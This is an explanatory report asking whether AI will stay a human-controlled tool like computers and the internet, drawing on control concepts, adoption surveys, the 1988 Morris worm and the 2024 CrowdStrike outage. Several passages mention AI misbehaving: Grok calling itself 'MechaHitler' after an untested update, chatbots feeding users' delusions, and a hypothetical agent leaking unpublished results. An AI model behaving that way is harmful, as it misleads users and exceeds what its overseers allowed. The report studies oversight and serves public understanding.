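# Living with AI and living with computers and the internet: are AI systems tools under human control?

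## What does it mean to call AI a tool under human control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or answering a question. Many people expect to live with AI as they live with computers and the internet. Their reasoning is roughly that societies got used to those technologies, which also looked threatening at first, and that people will stay in charge of AI because people make it too, and it does what they direct.

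Green (2026) makes this argument in *AI is our most powerful tool*. He was an engineer in the 1970s, when electronic calculators made the slide rule obsolete. He points out that calculators did not replace engineers, because a calculator could not decide which bridge to build or whether the design was safe. Accountants and secretaries later feared that the personal computer would replace them too, but it changed their work without taking away their authority. Green grants that AI is far more sophisticated, but he thinks the old principle still applies because no computer ever set the rules, bought itself or put itself into service.

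The view of AI as another tool under human control combines two claims. The first is that AI will spread and settle into ordinary life much as computers and the internet did. The second is that people direct AI and will continue to do so. People often make one claim without the other. For *Artificial Intelligence at work*, the Philippine newspaper SunStar asked young readers about AI in the workplace. A pharmacy student saw no need to worry because AI systems need human guidance, oversight and input to function. A business development officer called AI another cycle of change, like smartphones and personal computers, and did not mention control.

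The claim that AI is like the internet and the claim that it is under human control could each be true without the other. Some well-informed people think we are already close to a situation where the analogy holds but control fails. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two groups of writers who disagree about almost everything long-term list what they agree on. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI transforms the world within about a decade. The other is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI is a "normal technology" that people should understand and govern like electricity or the internet. Both groups expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet. They also say that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, and that people should treat every AI system as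 possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see no contradiction between this and their view, because they look to mechanisms besides alignment to keep AI under control. But then the control comes from those mechanisms rather than from AI's similarity to the internet.

People could also keep control of AI even if the analogy with computers and the internet fails. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. If those trucks arrived and each did exactly what its owner directed, people would still control them. But Theusch would lose his job, perhaps much faster than the word processor changed secretaries' work.

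People can also confuse the claim that humans control AI with the claim that they should. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, describes AI as an advanced tool that *should* remain firmly under human control and serve human purposes. Green likewise wants safeguards that keep meaningful human oversight of important medical, legal and military decisions. These are sensible demands, but they are not evidence that control exists, and there would be little reason to make them if control were guaranteed. The American public seems to be demanding control more than claiming that it exists. The Los Angeles Times article reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults,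 found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others.

### The basic terms

In this report, a tool is something a person uses for their own purpose while directing its use. The same AI can therefore be a tool for one person and not for another, as when an employer uses it to screen an applicant. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* may partly reflect this difference. In that survey, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves.

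Economists call computers and the internet general-purpose technologies. According to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, such technologies spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving, and make it easier to invent other things. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet among the historical examples. None of the three features concerns control, and steam engines had all of them even though some of their boilers exploded.

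People write the instructions in conventional software, either line by line or through other programs they have written. If a spreadsheet adds a column wrongly, someone can find the faulty instruction and correct it. By contrast, developers do not write the rules that a learned system ends up with. Its behaviour comes from numbers called weights. The developers choose a large amount of data and a measure for scoring the system's outputs, and an automatic process called training uses the data to adjust the weights so that the outputs score better.

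*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a program that developers train to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program sorts new pictures without a mistake, but it does so by responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures but not the husky pictures. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Nobody wrote a rule about snow, so reading the program's instructions would not have revealed one.

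A language model is a learned system that produces text. That text can include commands that other programs carry out, so a language model can also operate other software. Most current AI agents rely on this ability. An agent is an AI system that is given a goal and then chooses and carries out a series of actions towards it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "secretary agent" that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, dozens of items an hour, and passes on to her only what needs her attention. Some writers reserve the word "agent" for beings with forethought and intentions, and Margaryan denies on that ground that AI is an agent at all, but the weaker meaning is enough to describe what the software does.

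### Five senses of control

"Control" is the hardest word in the claim because people use it to mean several things. The AP-NORC question is about a government keeping a technology in human hands. In the same article, Theusch is talking about his own power when he says there is nothing he can do to control AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* finds that workers and business leaders connect the question of who is in charge to their own livelihoods, and to what control they have over what they do and produce.

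This report distinguishes five senses of control: authorship, specification, prediction, intervention and collective control. The list is the report's own, and the literature has no agreed one. Each sense is a matter of degree, and a thing can be well under control in one sense but hardly at all in another.

Authorship means that people made the system, but it does not guarantee that they can control it. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has an author who wrote every line of it. Once the worm is spreading, that author may have no way to recall it and may have no more control over it than anyone else.

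Specification means that people decided in advance what the system does. For example, a thermostat's maker and owner decide that the heating comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above it, and the thermostat does nothing else. If the thermostat hangs in a cold draught, however, it will overheat the room while still following the rule, so specifying the rule does not guarantee the comfortable room that people wanted from it.

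A guard dog is nearly the reverse case. No one designed its brain or wrote instructions for it, but an owner who has lived with it for some years can still tell fairly well that it will bark at the postman and tolerate the children. This is the third sense, prediction, which means that people can tell beforehand how the system will behave. The owner's predictions are based on watching the dog in familiar situations, so they are less reliable in an unfamiliar one, such as when a stranger's toddler climbs over the fence.

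Intervention means that people can notice what the system is doing, and stop or correct it. Companies are controlled more in this way than in any other. Not even the directors can predict what a company will be selling in ten years, but they can dismiss a manager, and a court can wind the company up. Noticing matters as much as stopping, because a board that doesn't learn of a fraud for five years can't use its power to intervene during that time.

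Leaded petrol shows the need for a fifth sense, collective control, which is a society's ability to set rules for a technology, change its course or give it up. Engineers made the fuel and specified its contents. They knew the lead would stop engines knocking, and any driver could switch the engine off. For a single car, the fuel was under control in all four of the senses above. But the exhaust of millions of cars put lead into the air that everyone breathed, and no driver could prevent this by leaving one car at home. Governments did eventually ban the fuel, but getting it out of the world's cars took most of a century.

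The senses support one another. It is easier to stop a thing in time if its behaviour is predictable, and a society can write better rules for a technology that it can inspect. But control in one sense does not prove control in another. The everyday argument about AI starts from authorship ("people made it"), adds something like specification ("it does what people direct") and concludes that there is intervention or collective control ("people will stay in charge"). The worm shows that this conclusion does not follow from authorship alone. There may be a good reason to accept it in the case of AI, but that reason has to come from facts about how AI systems behave and what people can do about them.

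### Meaningful human control

The related philosophical idea of "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them, but nobody had said in detail what such control consists of. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that many authors agree some form of it is needed but often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

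Later writers mostly start from the account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who adapt it from a theory of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. They set two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. The system must also detect the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander will not fire on children, for example, the weapon has to behave differently when children are present. The wolf-and-husky program fails a test of this kind even when it labels every picture correctly, because its answers depend on the snow rather than the animal.

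The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the military, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Everyone is competent in some way, but the condition fails because no one person meets both requirements. The result is a "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

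These conditions do not match the five senses one to one. Tracking is close to specification, but it also requires the system to respond to people's reasons, not just the rule they wrote down, so the thermostat in the draught would fail. Tracing requires a fair amount of prediction, and it also requires someone to accept responsibility, which is not part of any of the five senses. Authorship alone satisfies neither condition. As for intervention, a person can have a place in the process and still lack control, for example if their whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. On this account, control does not always require someone standing by, provided that the people who sent the system out understood it well enough.

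Baum and colleagues argue that both conditions are harder to meet for agents. If the research head approves every message her secretary agent sends, she loses the benefit of having it. If she only reviews the general pattern once a month, she may find out too late that it has been sharing unpublished results a little too freely. They propose moving much of the control to before the agent starts. She would set down the rules, the values and the occasions on which it must stop and ask, then revise them after inspecting what it did. In the terms used above, this puts more weight on specification and keeps intervention for the occasions she has named in advance.

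Meaningful human control also covers less than its name suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under such control and still pursue bad goals. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack using a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war has control of the weapon, and is guilty because of that control. The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. These may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, so an AI system might meet both conditions while people such as Theusch have no say in what it is for.

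## Is AI spreading through society as computers and the internet did?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity is how much people produce with a given amount of work and equipment. American companies had been buying computers for years, yet productivity was growing far more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists called this the productivity paradox. The slowdown lasted most of another decade, with output per hour rising by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, according to the economic historian Paul David (2000) in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. This history matters for AI because people who expect to live with AI as they lived with computers are assuming, among other things, that they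 will have as much time to adjust.

### The dynamo and the computer

David (1990) pointed out that someone in 1900 could have said about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, what Solow said about computers. Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1882, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The motors' share reached 11% in 1904, passed 50% around 1920 and was nearly 80% in 1929.

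*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why factory owners had good reasons to delay rebuilding their factories around electric motors. In an older factory, steam or water power turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section, so the building and the order of work stayed the same. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them, and changes in one department no longer stopped the others. But this usually required a new factory, and it did not pay to replace an old one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than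 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Electricity was only one cause of this. Regional utilities had made power much cheaper, partly because they had escaped regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. Because the forty-year delay depended on American politics, wages and old buildings as well as on motors, it is a poor basis for predicting how many years AI will take. The reason for the delay is a better guide to AI, since people can change a source of power fairly quickly but take much longer to rebuild their work around it.

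David saw a similar problem with computers. Companies first used personal computers for the tasks that fitted most easily into the existing organisation, such as producing better-looking reports and slides. This did little to change how people worked together, and they had to keep taking time to learn new software. Some real benefits were also left out of the statistics, such as airline reservation desks that answered the telephone all night.

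David calculated that the two technologies had spread at the same pace. The share of factory power supplied by motors on the factory floor grew by about 26% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services that businesses got from their equipment grew by about 26% a year from 1979 to 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks, because his figures for computers stopped in 1992 and he extended the trend to 1997. Rival explanations of the paradox were that the statistics were wrong or that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. US productivity growth had picked up by the time David wrote in 2000, but many economists thought it too early to say why.

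### Four stages between a new method and changed work

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that AI is a "normal technology", expect it to follow a similar course. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They distinguish four stages between a new method and its full effect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

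Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Researchers measure its progress with benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. They can lose years by crowding around fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks, the kind of learned system behind today's AI, for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast the methods improve.

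Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. The test is whether professionals work better with the product than without it. Developers often get stuck at this stage because a model that can do a task may not yet do it reliably. The program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also learned through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round of driving on real roads safe. Hospitals had the same problem with reliability when they used a tool from the software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly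 predicting what the doctor already knew.

Early adoption, which surveys measure, is the stage when individuals start using the product. They have to find out what it is good for, change their habits and learn to avoid its mistakes, and they do this slowly where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

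Adaptation is the last stage, in which organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology. Its effects show up in economic statistics, and the rebuilt factories of the 1920s are the model for it. It is the hardest stage to predict because it often requires many people to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious.

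### How many people use AI, and how much

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet on the simplest measure, the share of people who use it. The best comparison comes from a repeated US survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They modelled their questions on those the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, and they count the years from each technology's first mass-market product.

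In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, nearly 40% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. By comparison, the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024). *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that generative AI had also spread faster at work than the personal computer had. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, for May 2026, when 62% of adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. These may be underestimates, since people do not always notice when a program they use has AI in it.

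Narayanan and Kapoor object that this measure counts users but not how much they use AI. Someone who occasionally asks a free chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who bought a personal computer in the early 1980s, who had spent a lot of money and presumably meant to use it. The 40% in August 2024 translated into only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, and they think it quite possible that generative AI has spread more slowly than the personal computer did. They may be right, but the top of that range is seven times the bottom, and they give no matching figure for hours spent on early personal computers, so the claim that AI has spread more slowly is less well supported than the claim that it reached more people sooner.

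More recent evidence suggests that AI use is still light. Bick and colleagues found that people who used AI at work spent about as many hours a week on it in May 2026 as in November 2024, although more people used it. They call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In about four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but only about one occupation in six exceeded 70%, and no single task exceeded 70%. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of users reported using generative AI every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. Of the surveys collected there, two show use at work growing towards 50% of workers, and another shows it falling.

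Ordinary obstacles also seem to explain the differences between occupations. About 81% of computer programmers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with under 8% of receptionists. Clerical workers in general use it less than one would expect from estimates of what AI could help with. Bick and colleagues suggest that some lack the computer skills and that rules about compliance and private data stop others. In occupations where use is higher than expected, workers tend to have more freedom in how they do their jobs.

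But shallow use may deepen. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and people who take it up at work are more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues think many people make a one-off effort to learn to use AI for something obviously helpful, then try it on other things. If so, use will deepen even if the models don't improve.

Companies seem to expect AI to spread slowly. Senior executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, forecast that a net 4% of firms would start using AI over the next three years. In most of the countries, they expected the use of generative AI to fall and the use of other kinds to grow. Executives can be wrong about technology, but their expectations matter because they would have to order the kind of reorganisation that made electricity profitable.

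ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. This is the figure most often quoted to show how fast AI is spreading, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses it to argue that people are taking up AI faster than most earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons prove very little, because a social network is nearly useless until one's friends have joined, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and charged for it. Many of ChatGPT's first users were also just curious, and a year later the total had apparently grown only to 200 million.

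"Thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a success for product design, which fits their view that products matter more than raw capability. But it also shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle for a huge number of people at once, without their having to learn anything, whereas a country's factories could not be rebuilt that way.

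The economic effects of AI are harder to see than the number of people using it. Using the August 2024 figures, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. They say professionals who try AI products in realistic conditions generally benefit, but modestly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. A free service can be worth a lot to people without adding much to measured output, as David noted about the all-night reservation desks, so the two estimates are compatible. Neither figure is evidence that AI has yet reorganised work as electric motors did in the 1920s.

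### Must capable AI spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment makes a capability available, and diffusion is its uptake in people's work and lives. An AI company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but most of them may ignore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is moving unusually fast as an illusion, then changed their minds. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had several years to get used to it. At first they could not afford a personal computer, so they tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. When they did get a connection, it was slow and expensive and there were few websites, so they learned gradually as prices fell and the internet grew. With AI, people can try a new use the same afternoon they hear about it. They have to keep deciding whether to bother,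 while others tell them they will be left behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, argues that they look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for the software and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. Because language models are general and take instructions in ordinary language, people can use them at work much as they would consult an assistant, often without asking their employer. The paper also points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself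 "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions once it was back.

The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use AI. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures date from about the same time, so the gap probably comes from which doctors the researchers asked and what they counted as use. One of the AI Futures writers, a doctor near San Francisco, says that 76% feels about right, but his colleagues may not be typical. AI Futures is right that a doctor can use AI without the hospital adopting it, but that doesn't mean hospitals will reorganise quickly.

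AI Futures' stronger point is that widespread use may not matter most. Its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and the military. An AI company can use its newest models in its own research immediately, without having to persuade a slow institution to adopt them. If those models speed up the research enough, the company could develop far more capable AI while most offices were still learning how to use the older models. AI Futures also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance, since a government official could base a major policy on a single conversation with a chatbot.

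The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both expect fairly gradual diffusion until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans in virtually everything they do. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such AI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. It could do much of the adapting itself, which would remove the main reason for slow diffusion. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The history of the dynamo cannot settle this disagreement, because electric motors could not help redesign factories. In the joint statement, both groups also expected AI to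 remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, but developers have since given agents much longer tasks.

### What the speed of uptake can show

The speed of uptake matters mainly for collective control, because a society needs time to work out its rules. If most workplaces take twenty years to reorganise around AI, schools can change what they teach, and legislators can see some of the effects before they legislate. Based on figures up to May 2026, societies seem to have some time left, but less warning than they had with the internet, because so many people already have AI.

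Even when change is slow on average, some effects can arrive before people have prepared for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions, and the delusions that some users developed in long conversations with chatbots, surprised most observers. These harms could occur before companies redesigned their offices. Surveys of the public would also reveal little about what an AI company was doing with its own models.

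None of this evidence shows whether AI systems do what people direct them to do. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half of factory power, but people could switch them off in 1882 as well as in 1920. Pocket calculators replaced slide rules much faster, and people had just as much control over them. Epic's sepsis tool failed at its only task, even though it was used in hospitals, which are among the most cautious adopters of new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor base their economic forecast on barriers to diffusion and their safety argument on limits outside the model, and they say that a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other.

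## How much control did people have over computers and the internet?

The comparison with computers and the internet is reassuring only if people controlled those technologies. People mostly controlled individual computers, since anyone using one could switch it off. They had much less control once they connected them to one another. Two unusually well-documented examples are a worm that spread beyond its author's control in 1988 and a security update that crashed millions of computers in 2024.

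### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and government sites, and Morris wanted to show how poor their security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes his plan to release a worm that would spread widely without drawing attention and use too little computing time to disrupt anyone's work. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users of one computer into another without a password.

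Morris knew that several copies of the worm on one computer would slow it down and expose the worm, so he had the worm check each computer for a copy and not install another if it found one. An administrator could then have protected a computer by making it always signal that it had a copy. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that signal. He also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear out the extra copies. But he underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computers, so even one time in seven produced far more copies than he had expected.

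Spafford (1991) gives a slightly different account of the rule in *The Internet Worm Incident*. He was a computer scientist at Purdue University, one of the places the worm reached. He reports that one copy in seven never checked for others. He adds that copies on a heavily loaded computer could fail to detect each other, so overloading weakened the check that Morris had included to prevent it.

The worm first ran at about 5 p.m. on 2 November. Before midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, MIT and the University of Utah, among others. The computer that connected Utah to the wider network soon had about a hundred tasks waiting, when fewer than ten was normal for such a computer at that time of night. Princeton's main computer crashed shortly after midnight.

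Morris soon saw what was happening, but he could not call the copies back, and he had designed them to be hard to find and kill. He phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm. Because the worm had overloaded the computers and the network, the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. By then other people had worked out how to stop it.

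Morris wrote the worm and specified much of its behavior, including the rule that did the damage. But he failed to predict what that rule would do on thousands of connected computers, and when he tried to intervene, he had to use the network the worm had clogged.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected, and no organisation was responsible for an official count. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, shows that the usual figure of 6,000 rests on weak evidence. People at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10% of their machines, and someone apparently applied that percentage to the whole internet, even though other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

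The same researcher put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because two government laboratories together estimated their losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time. The worm did not destroy any files, but experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased them, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks. So the damage stayed small largely because Morris had not written the worm to do more harm.

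### A faulty update without an attacker

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. Its program, Falcon, monitors each computer for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends out small data files that describe new things to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. Fortune (2024) reported grounded flights, television channels off the air, and disruption at banks, hospitals and shops.

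CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between two parts of the system. One expected 21 pieces of information about an event on the computer, but the other supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because the company's tests, and the first files it sent out, accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so Falcon never had to look there. The July file required a particular value. Falcon looked for it past the end of its list and, because the software runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

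CrowdStrike had an automatic check for faulty files, but the check was also designed for 21 pieces of information, so the file passed. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says CrowdStrike released the file partly because it trusted this check and because earlier files had worked. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the data files it sent to customers' computers.

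CrowdStrike noticed quickly and withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but someone had to repair by hand each computer that had already crashed. About 99% of the computers running Falcon were back by 29 July, ten days later.

The best evidence of how this affected the public comes from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a system that checked from outside whether hospitals' online services were responding. The researchers had built it to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. On the day of the faulty update, it detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including access to records and scans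 and the monitoring of unborn babies. More than half of the hospital services whose recovery the researchers timed were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days.

Tully and colleagues measured from outside, so they could not see whether staff had found another way to reach a patient's records, and they did not measure whether any patient came to harm. Some of the failures may have had other causes, but one of the two methods detected 128 that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks, so coincidence can explain only a small share of them.

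Falcon includes some machine learning, but CrowdStrike says the data files are separate from it. The fault was in conventional software. People had specified everything in it, but in two places that did not match. Customers had also given up a way to intervene, probably without thinking of it that way, because they could not delay a data file or try it on a few computers first. CrowdStrike later gave them more say over this.

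### How people regained control

On both occasions, people regained control through ordinary technical work. By 5 a.m. the day after the worm appeared, programmers at Berkeley had a first set of steps to stop it, including a patch (a small correction to a program). Others at Purdue found that creating a folder with a particular name kept the worm out. Most sites were clear of it within two days.

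But the repair was disorganised. Spafford found his computers so overloaded that he could not read his mail, including the message with Berkeley's patch. He thought the cause was a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. That afternoon his colleagues discovered that the worm had reinfected computers running the patched mail program, because it could still get in by another route. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over 12 hours but had not told everyone else. A further set of patches arrived corrupted.

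A review meeting on 8 November called for a central place where the people who ran the computers could report problems and get solutions (Castro, *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*). Within days, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, with five people at Carnegie Mellon University and over 100 specialists on call. The team could give advice but had no authority to make anyone follow it.

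A patch only helps those who install it. GAO found that many of the people in charge of the computers were researchers who did the job part-time, and some feared that an update would bring new errors. Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to intruders. Berkeley sent out a patch for another program in October 1988, and over the next two months intruders used the flaw it fixed to get into computers at two research organisations. One organisation had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders entered. The other was still waiting for a manufacturer to supply a patch for some of its machines.

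In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the defences that people added over the following decades. Companies began to pay bug bounties, rewards for reporting a flaw to the developer instead of exploiting it. Developers made browsers and operating systems safer and got better at distributing patches. They also automated much of the search for flaws. A "fuzzer", for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks, and can find flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use the same free tools, but defenders got more out of them because they knew their own systems better.

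Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue for resilience as a policy for AI, but they admit that the change was painful. For a time attackers had a clear advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down some of the biggest sites on the web. Coordination also improved slowly. In May 2000, as another virus, ILOVEYOU, was spreading, Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed better ways to issue warnings and coordinate its response. GAO had made much the same complaint eleven years earlier.

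People also did not always prevent failures that they knew how to prevent. One of the flaws Morris exploited was a program's failure to check whether incoming text would fit in the space set aside for it. Experienced programmers already knew about this kind of mistake, and Spafford predicted that they would keep making it as memories of the worm faded. In 2024 Falcon crashed because it did not check whether a twenty-first value existed before reading it, a closely related mistake. After the crash, CrowdStrike added the missing check, ran a fuzzer on that part of the program and introduced staged releases for its data files, though none of these methods was new.

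### Attempts to restrict the software

Governments also tried to control the technology by limiting who could have it. In the 1990s the US government worried that criminals would use encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software contain a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The restrictions were hard to enforce because encryption code is text that anyone can copy, as opponents showed by printing the code for one method on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

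After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

Kapoor and Narayanan tell both stories as a warning against restricting AI, so they had a reason to choose cases where restriction went badly. They also acknowledge that restrictions on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable, though at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Software doesn't require any material that is similarly hard to get.

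Society had some collective control over the internet, which judges and legislators exercised when they loosened or narrowed the rules. They also kept some rules, including a 1986 law against entering certain computers without permission. A jury convicted Morris under that law, and his sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to show only that he meant to enter the computers, not that he meant to cause damage. In these few cases at least, laws aimed at what people did with software or information lasted, while laws aimed at the software or information itself failed. But laws against what people do are enforced after the offence, and the 1986 law had not stopped Morris.

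### Could anyone switch the internet off?

In 1988, nobody could switch off the whole internet. It consisted of more than 500 separate networks, each with its own managers, and no organisation ran them all. GAO thought this arrangement had helped the internet grow but had also left nobody clearly responsible for protecting it from worms.

People could still disconnect their own part of the network. During the worm attack, many sites cut themselves off, and the Defense Department closed the mail links between its military network and the main research network for almost a day. This gave some protection, but it also kept out the instructions for removing the worm, which were sent over the same network. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected their computers.

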